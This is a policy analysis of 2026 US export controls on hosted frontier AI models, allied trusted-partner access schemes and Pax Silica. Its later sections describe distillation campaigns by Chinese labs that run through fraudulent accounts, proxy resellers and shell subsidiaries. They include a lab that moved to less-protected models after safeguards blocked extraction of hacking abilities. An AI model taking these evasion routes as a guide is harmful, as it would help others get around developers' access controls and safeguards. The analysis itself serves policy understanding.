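On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of trusted partners. Officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release, and OpenAI had told them who the partners were. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for future releases. According to Axios, it also said such reviews were not sustainable.

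No one has reported that the government had sent OpenAI an export-control letter. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take its main competitor's best models off the market, which must have made the request harder to refuse. Most foreign customers could not use the model, much as under a licence requirement. They also had less recourse, because without a formal restriction they had no licence to apply for and no order to challenge in court.

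### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers in the June letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not rely on 4E091, although it was still formally in force. It would have been of little use because it covered only weights, and BIS had exempted the permanent employees of American and other Tier 1 companies from its deemed-export requirement.

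Neither power fits the order well. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they find no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person. The statute behind the emerging-technology power sets out a process of consultation between agencies and public notice. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed it. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models on public sale had the same capability, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access.

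The more basic question is whether a foreigner who prompts a model and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, divides this question by what the government might be trying to control.

If the government is controlling the weights, its case is strong, because weights are clearly technology and a foreign employee who works with them directly has probably received a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so this theory covers only some of Anthropic's staff.

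Alternatively, it could be controlling the answers. The EAR defines technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberweapon might well qualify. Users do receive the answers, so something clearly crosses the border. But most answers are harmless, and Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models themselves without naming any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

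The department could instead be controlling access itself, which is how Anthropic understood the order, but that would conflict with the department's own past advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS excluded remote use of software from export controls as long as the provider hands over no technology or source code. The industry has relied on these opinions ever since, and they were still on the BIS website when the June letter went out.

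Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two points against the department. First, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology to anyone. Second, the deemed-export rule in the EAR leaves out object code, the form of software that machines run, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it, slowly and imperfectly, to source code, which people can read. Commerce might reply that a determined customer can similarly extract much of a model's ability through distillation, but it is hard to see why that possibility should count for more.

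The distillation argument would also be too narrow to justify banning light users, such as a Danish accountant who asks three questions a day, even if a court accepted it. Distillation takes queries in bulk, so the risk might justify a limit on heavy use or a duty to watch for it.

One of the arguments on the other side is also weak. The EAR does not cover published software, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exception because Fable 5 was available to the public. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the withdrawn service, but no customer had a copy of the model. A litigant may plead in the alternative that customers never receive the model and that Anthropic has published it, but it is awkward to argue both.

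The published analyses lean against the department on hosted access. The Harvard essay calls treating an ordinary exchange with a model as a release "a considerable stretch", though Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least facially plausible. The weakness of the department's position has not hurt it so far, because Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated instead of suing.

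### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities the Commerce Department can license, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The *Remote Access Security Act*'s sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. But the U.S. House of Representatives' version is drafted very differently from the U.S. Senate's (2025).

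| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to listed countries, including China |
| Means of access | Any network connection, including the internet | Cloud infrastructure services only |
| Location of user | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States |
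| Finding required | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

Under the House version, Lutnick could probably have issued his June order with little legal difficulty, provided that a model counts as an item under the EAR. Nothing in the text would protect allies. Under the Senate version he could not have issued the order, for three reasons. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, is not a "foreign person of concern" unless it has ties to a listed country. The bill uses "infrastructure" to mean raw computing capacity on which customers run their own software, so a customer who sends prompts to a model is not renting it. And since November the control list has had no entry for model weights.

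The bill also bears on the argument over whether existing law covers remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, notes that the 2018 statute does not explicitly address remote access, and the Mayer Brown lawyers infer that Congress thinks BIS needs a new power to control it. This is fair but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill to make an existing power explicit, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law.

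The Senate had still not passed the bill in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The annual defence bill may still achieve part of its purpose. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list four chip-control bills whose language lawmakers want to attach to the defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them, but the current draft of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, though not to AI models.

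### Legion's lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes software for litigators and was building Fable 5 into its products. Its developers in Canada lost access along with everybody else. The company sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

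Legion asked the court to strike the order down. It argues that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* recounts its argument that no classification on the control list covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also argues that a model's output may count as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some emergency economic powers.

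Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and the status of the case is unclear. American courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute has ended, but they make an exception when the defendant could easily resume the conduct. Legion could argue that this exception applies because Lutnick never conceded that he lacked the power to issue the order. Unless a court accepts that argument or the government issues another order, no court will decide the question of hosted access.

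### Powers available for a future order

The option with the firmest legal basis is for BIS to put model weights back on the control list. BIS could also reuse the Diffusion Rule's foreign direct product rule to cover models that foreign companies train on American chips. Such a control would stop unlicensed transfers of weights to data centres abroad, but it would not affect hosted access.

The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest that BIS could address access itself by publishing an entry under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, with technical criteria that would apply to every developer. Publishing the criteria would show companies and foreign governments which models Washington is worried about, but it would not answer the objection that hosted access is not an export.

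The Treasury Department could try sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, so the act is better suited than the EAR to controlling a service. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to restrict informational materials. The existing emergency order on information technology also deals with threats from foreign adversaries, mostly through imports, so it would be poorly suited to cutting off an ally such as Denmark.

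The quickest option is still to send another is-informed letter, which takes effect on delivery and requires no public consultation. The next letter may also be easier to obey. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' citizenship and nationality. A developer with this information could cut off foreign users and keep Americans connected, and Washington would then face much less pressure at home to restore the service.

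## Offers to allies: trusted-partner access and Pax Silica

Until June 2026, a company in Norway or Japan could buy access to an American model from its developer without its government having to do anything for Washington. With its June order, the Commerce Department showed that it could block foreigners' access to a model. It could also restore access only for countries whose governments do something Washington wants.

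Suppose the department closed a new model to all foreign users, then exempted any country that required its cloud companies to identify their customers and report attempts to distil the model. If Norway passed such a law, its grid operator could use the model to look for flaws in its control software. Otherwise, the operator would have to use an older model. The December 2024 exemption for chipmaking tools worked similarly, but it freed allied sellers from a licence requirement, whereas this one would give allied buyers access to the model.

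The offer of trusted-partner access is only as strong as the gap between the models Washington holds back and the ones anyone can buy. That gap was wide while the June order was in force. Once Fable 5 was back on general sale, an ally would have been bargaining only for Mythos 5 and early use of unreleased models. An ally also has to believe that its access will last, because it would be changing its law now in return for benefits spread over years.

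### Project Glasswing

Anthropic ran an access scheme, Project Glasswing, before any government did. In April 2026 it offered its new Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). By the time of the June order, the members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations in more than 15 countries, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

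Anthropic chose Glasswing's members and dealt with them directly. Nobody asked the members' governments for anything, so Glasswing gave those governments no reason to adopt controls. The June order cut off the foreign members, and Lutnick's partial exemption did not readmit them. After Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, Anthropic and the administration continued a planned expansion to 150 more organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* adds that the Commerce Department can still pull back access at its discretion.

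### The proposal at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order. Around the opening dinner, Lutnick and several delegations discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One source said the partners could be countries or companies. Partners would use the models to build better defences against rivals such as China.

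It isn't clear who first proposed the trusted-partner scheme. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that representatives of several member countries raised it with Lutnick. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Lutnick "had talked about the proposal with European diplomats", as quoted in Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. That wording could describe either an American or a European proposal. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies and remained committed to addressing its security concerns about the model.

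The allies argued publicly that wider access was in America's own interest. Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that President Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, pointed out that European and American financial systems are interconnected, which implies that a European bank with unrepaired software also endangers American banks. At the time, no European bank had Mythos. Neither leader is reported to have offered export controls or customer checks in exchange. By their reasoning, Washington should widen access even if it gets nothing in return, which makes it harder to trade access for commitments like these.

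The G7 leaders made modest written promises on AI in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with regulators and companies. They asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share information and identify best practices in light of recent frontier models, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another more. They did not mention trusted partners or access to models, or commit to joint controls on models. Their call for all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" was in a passage about energy and other commodities.

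Macron described a more ambitious plan at his closing press conference (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). He said that democracies must keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes, and that they cannot do so by refusing to cooperate with each other. He announced a "platform" on which a number of democracies would set common standards and share what they learn about security, and said that ministers would finalise it in September. No one else at Evian came as close in public to linking access with shared controls, but this was Macron's account of a discussion, not a text that the United States had signed. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that France had built the agenda to avoid subjects on which Washington would not engage, including broad governance of digital technology. That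 would explain why the statement was less ambitious than the press conference.

The September deadline slipped. That month Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, but nobody had launched one. The G7's digital ministers did not meet until 20 October, online, for the first time since May. They discussed sharing information and responding quickly to cyberattacks that involve advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risk, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. The meeting produced a chair's statement, and 日本時事新聞's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026) reports that a high-level expert group is one option for further work.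 By then the G7 was working on how to judge models and respond to attacks, and had left Washington to decide who may use the models.

### Ankara and the White House list

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Lutnick withdrew the June order. Two days before the summit, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European allies were frustrated at having to wait while Washington decided who could use the most capable hacking models, and that the official programme would barely touch on the issue. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that adversaries can obtain the same capabilities as allies, so it matters who moves first. But the Financial Times had reported in June that OpenAI was giving NATO itself and the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its GPT-5.5 model.

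Meanwhile, in mid-July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use the newest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints the CNBC report, includes both statements. They are compatible, because a government can leave a company free to release a model and still strongly influence who gets it first.

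By September the arrangement was known as the "trusted partner" programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for a place in it, although people outside the administration found the scheme unclear. The administration had finalised its voluntary framework for testing new models in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

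The term "trusted partner" has two meanings. At Evian it would have meant a foreign country or company that Washington exempted from a ban. In the White House programme it means a company that gets a model some weeks or months before the public does. Public accounts do not link this early access to anything the partner's government does. If American firms could not work out the terms, a manufacturer in Munich had little chance of finding out whether it could apply, and there was no condition the German government could meet on its behalf.

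### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain is the clearest test so far of how secure an ally's access is. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason: "Because they're American companies". The request appears to delay the British tests without cancelling them. But the tests are useful mainly because they happen before release, when a developer can still fix what the testers find. If the American review takes all 30 days that the June executive order allows before release,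 the British testers will receive the model at about the same time as everyone else.

The institute already lacked access to one important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In a letter published in September, it disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave no explanation.

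On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. When Bloomberg pressed him on how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was also "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit.

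His announcement leaves some doubt about how much access Britain regained. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the White House had made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, so they have not had to say whether it regained full access.

Nobody has suggested that Britain caused the interruption, for example by leaking a model or failing to protect one, and there is no public sign that it adopted any control to end it. The White House acted by request, as it had with GPT-5.6, and published no condition that Britain could satisfy. This matters for any attempt to trade access for controls, because an ally will tighten its rules to keep access if it thinks access depends on them. Britain's access seems to have depended on the mood in Washington and a minister's persistence.

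Britain has since renewed its AI security partnership with Canada. *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026) provides for compatible security standards, exchanges on testing methods and possibly coordinated evaluations. The partnership cannot replace access, however, because the two countries still need American developers to give them the models they want to evaluate.

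### Pax Silica

The State Department's broader offer is Pax Silica, a coalition it leads to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined around its second summit in Washington, on 25 and 26 June 2026. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* puts the membership after the summit at 24, though other counts differ slightly depending on how they treat the EU and Taiwan.

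Pax Silica's membership does not match the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule. India signed in February 2026, a year after the rule put it in the second tier. The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, also second-tier countries, are members, but Canada, a first-tier country and a member of the G7, is not. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the coalition's promise of access a reversal of the rule.

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short text that members sign, covers both sides of a possible bargain, in which allies get access to technology and help protect it. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology shaping the AI economy, and an earlier paragraph lists frontier foundation models among the parts of the supply chain on which they want to cooperate. They also recognise that it is important to work together when they enforce their "respective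 policies" for keeping sensitive technologies safe from undue access, influence or control.

Neither half obliges anyone to do much, and a government could sign the declaration without changing its law. The commitment to "endeavour" only requires members to try, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner. The protection clause refers to each country's "respective policies", so a member with no policy on model access has nothing to enforce. Members express an understanding of the importance of cooperation but do not promise to cooperate. The declaration does not list controlled items or require customer checks or security standards for model weights.

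At the June summit 35 governments also signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support light regulation and investment in data centres, want to advance "both open and closed-source models", plan joint research, and will look for chances to export their AI technology together. The statement does not require them to restrict access, and to the extent that it encourages open-weight releases, it works against restriction. Helberg presented it in that spirit, telling the summit that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", as quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

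The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on 25 June. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives the reasons as stronger supply chains, new business for European companies and the EU's own technological sovereignty. On that day the June order still barred Europeans from both Anthropic models. A State Department representative told The National that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition rests on that understanding. Britain's case is no more reassuring, since it had been a founding signatory for nine months when the White House asked developers to withhold their models from the British institute.

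Bean considers the coalition the best available vehicle for American technology diplomacy, but finds in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it has produced few tangible outcomes so far, and warns that it will fail if partners see no clear benefits. One project, Pax Pass, does resemble a real exchange. In this pilot for goods shipped through Panama, trusted companies would accept cargo verification and risk assessment in return for faster processing. Bean notes that the tracking data could also help enforce export controls on chips. The terms are fairly concrete because a container has a known sender, route and contents. Nobody in the coalition has yet proposed an equivalent for model access.

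### The draft letter to 35 governments

China now has a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. It had 38 members a month later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both it and Pax Silica.

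The State Department responded by drafting a letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. In the draft, which Reuters saw (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the department tells the governments to "choose deliberately" and warns that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

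The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether it would change the wording first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". There has been no public sign since that the letter was sent.

The letter has weaknesses as a way of obtaining joint controls. The demand in the published passages is that governments stay out of a Chinese organisation, which would not by itself protect American models. A country could leave it, or never join, and still let its data centres rent chips to Chinese companies. The letter is also addressed to governments that signed only the June statement, so the department would be threatening some recipients with exclusion from a coalition they have not joined.

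The penalty is also mild. Reuters describes the benefit of Pax Silica membership as access to shared investment opportunities, and nothing published makes the use of frontier models conditional on membership. Kazakhstan's government hoped for investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure when it joined, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. If the United States expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose a partner recruited partly for its critical minerals.

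AI Central argues that Pax Silica and the Chinese body do not conflict, because Pax Silica deals with minerals, chips and manufacturing, while the Chinese body deals with standards and training. This understates the overlap, since the Pax Silica declaration also covers frontier models and data networks. But the overlap is small enough that most governments could join both without breaking any commitment on model access in either text.

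### Vetting, obligations and revocation

A working scheme would have to settle whether Washington clears countries or companies, a question left open at Evian. The choice decides whether the offer of access can induce a government to change its policy. If Washington clears a bank in Frankfurt directly, the bank gets access and the German government gains nothing by changing its law. Washington can still impose conditions on the bank by contract, but German officials would have no part in enforcing them. If Washington clears Germany as a whole, the German government can earn access for the country by changing its law, and can later lose it.

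Clearing a country is cruder, however, because every company there would qualify, including local subsidiaries of Chinese firms. BIS could exclude buyers with a Chinese parent company, as it did with sellers in the chipmaking rule, but it would then depend on the ally to know who owns local companies. A mixed scheme, in which Washington clears the country and the ally nominates and checks the users, would give each government a reason to do its share of the vetting.

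Developers know their customers best, but they profit from admitting them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models rather than users. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported in May that the Commerce center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said it was short of staff and computing power compared with the big companies. Screening thousands of foreign organisations would add to its work. Solomon's proposed board would give allies a say in which models are dangerous enough to restrict, but President Trump has rejected calls for such international regulation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, made a smaller request, telling Axios that he wants trusted partners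 included in the process so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Washington has not said what partners would have to do in return for access. The Diffusion Rule at least set conditions for a larger chip quota. For models, one plausible condition is a law on customer checks like the one imagined for Norway, with penalties for companies that pass access on. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced an assurance framework in February for what it expected Pax Silica to require, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Governments would find it harder to act on a guess, because they would need to draft legislation. The EU has already told Washington that EU legislation is not up for negotiation.

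The power to revoke access is the hardest part to share. Lutnick could alter his list of approved organisations at will, the White House needed only a request to interrupt British testing, and a developer can close an account on its own. Allied governments cannot veto these decisions. Some customers have already reacted to the risk. AI Central reports that Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the June ban. It also reports that Chinese models' share of usage by American firms on OpenRouter, a model marketplace, rose from about 11 per cent before February to over 30 per cent. The ban can explain only part of that rise, because the baseline predates the order by months and the Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less.

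Washington could make its offer more credible by writing the exemption into a published regulation, as it did for chipmaking tools, because it would then have to withdraw the exemption openly. A notice period would help more, since it would give a hospital or a bank time to prepare a replacement. American officials would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and by the standard of the June order a single reported jailbreak would count as an emergency.

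## Distillation, foreign resellers and subsidiaries

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Yet between May and July 2026 it traced more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

A ban on one country's users works only if the seller knows who its users are. The seller sees an account, a means of payment and a network address, and a Chinese lab can get all three in another country. If the United States forbids service to users in China and does nothing else, the lab needs only one careless or willing seller that the ban does not cover. The Commerce Department avoided this problem in June 2026 by banning every foreigner, which cut off allies too. Anthropic has caught users from barred countries reaching Claude through servers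 in the United States, so even that ban would have missed some people.

### Who stands between a model and its user

According to CNAS, a developer can detect a distillation campaign from four kinds of clue: what the prompts ask for, who the customer is, where the traffic comes from, and how the customer behaves over time. A developer that serves its model directly sees all four, but it sees only some of them when another company sells the access.

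Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run leading models for their own customers and can see as much of how those customers use them as a developer would. They have less reason to look for distillation, because their profits do not depend on any one model staying ahead and they also offer models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. A foreign cloud that resells a model under licence is in much the same position, but its staff and records are in another country.

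Aggregators such as OpenRouter give customers a single connection to models from many developers. Software companies use them to find the cheapest model for a task or to keep working when one provider fails. An aggregator can send requests under its own credentials, so the company running the model sees the aggregator instead of the customer. It also spreads requests over several hosts, so no single host sees a customer's full pattern of requests. The aggregator has the records that would identify the customer but has no duty to share them.

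Proxy sellers resell model access, without permission, to people whom the developers refuse to serve. The Chinese trade calls them "transfer stations", and internet scans by CNAS suggest they cluster in Hong Kong and Singapore. Most of their customers want help with coding or translation, and this ordinary traffic hides the distillation. The sellers are hard to pursue across borders. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

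A subsidiary in a third country can look like any other local customer, with its own address and bank account, and many Chinese companies have offices abroad for ordinary reasons. Some subsidiaries are harder to trace to their parent company. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that the Chinese lab MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect its customers' exchanges as training data.

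### From a Chinese parent to a server in Frankfurt

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese software group wants to train its own model on an American model's answers. It owns 60 per cent of a company in Singapore, which buys access from a local reseller. The reseller has an account with an American cloud provider, which runs the model in a data centre in Frankfurt. Each link in this chain resembles one that CNAS or Anthropic describes.

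**The parent and its subsidiary.** The parent has signed nothing with the developer, so the developer's terms do not bind it. If the parent is on the Entity List, American suppliers need a licence to send it goods, software or technology, but it is doubtful whether hosted access counts as any of these. Singapore's officials are best placed to check who owns the subsidiary, because most companies there must tell the state registry who controls them and the public cannot see that information.

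When a Chinese-owned subsidiary buys model access through a reseller, the reseller's own terms govern the sale. If the developer bars companies with Chinese majority owners, the reseller has to apply that bar only if its contract with the cloud provider requires it. The reseller could ask the subsidiary for ownership documents before opening an account, but it earns money on every request and may prefer not to know who owns its customer.

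Washington has the most power over the link between the cloud company and the reseller, because American law applies to the cloud company wherever its servers are. The cloud company's contract could require the reseller to identify its customers and allow audits to check that it does. Without such a clause, the cloud company sees a single large Singaporean customer with varied traffic. The cloud company can also examine prompts for signs of distillation, as far as its privacy promises allow.

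The contract between the cloud provider and the model developer determines what the developer learns about requests the cloud handles, which may be nothing. European data-protection law applies to any personal data in the traffic. German officials could visit the data centre, but export-control law probably gives them no power over who queries a model there.

The answers return to China within seconds, and nobody has exported a copy of the model. The cloud provider might recognise the distillation but doesn't know who owns the customer. The reseller and the Singaporean authorities can find that out, but they don't see the distillation. If Washington ordered the cloud provider to check its direct customers, it would find only the reseller, a real Singaporean business with valid papers. The check works only if it extends to the reseller's own customers, and the reseller is under Singaporean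 law.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), where they also assess that the Chinese government probably knew and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

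DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train its V3 model, a figure that startled American investors in early 2025. The agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

Some dates in the advisory conflict with when the models were released. The agencies list the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions of V3, so the agencies may be wrong only about when the distillation happened.

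The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot would have had at most a few weeks with the model before government testers examined Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, a Chinese lab was training on data from Fable 5 around the time Washington was keeping allied hospitals and banks from using the model.

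### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its own account in the same week. It had first disclosed three campaigns in February, which together involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had traced further activity to seven Chinese labs. All counts below are minimums.

| Company | Named by NSA, CISA and FBI | Anthropic's count, February 2026 | Anthropic's count, September 2026 |
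|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Yes | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Yes | 13 million | No count; ran a proxy service |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Yes | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| StepFun | Yes | None | None |
| Xiaomi | No | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
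| SenseTime | No | None | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The totals in the table cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000, which is closer than their totals suggest.

Not every exchange is training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, through a network of 5,380 accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training, but Anthropic does not say how many.

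Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence. In February it cited network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic sells a competing product and has lobbied for export controls, so it has reasons to present the problem as large. The American agencies name five of the same companies, though some of their information may have come from Anthropic and the other developers.

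Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An account's apparent location may be false, so this doesn't show that any Japanese company took part, but the Japanese authorities might be able to trace some of the accounts. Several labs seem to share suppliers. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, Alibaba switched to a second group, and some of those accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A government that closed one shared network could disrupt several labs at once, at least until they found another.

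European governments have their own reason to take an interest, which is privacy. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their users' conversations into Claude, many of them from routing services that Americans and Europeans commonly use. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic thinks this probably broke privacy laws. A European data-protection authority could investigate without taking a position on American technology policy.

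Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which only approved organisations can use. It may have missed some, but an impostor would find it harder to join a short list of known customers than to sign up for a public service. Zhipu tried to extract Fable 5's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, which they judged to be less well protected. Attacks could move between countries in the same way if some check resellers' customers and their neighbours do not.

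### How much distillation explains

The September advisory presents distillation as the main way Chinese labs are trying to close the gap. In April, however, the State Department told its diplomats that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests and lack their full performance. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. The advisory and the State Department could both be right if distillation helps Chinese labs a good deal but not enough for them to catch up.

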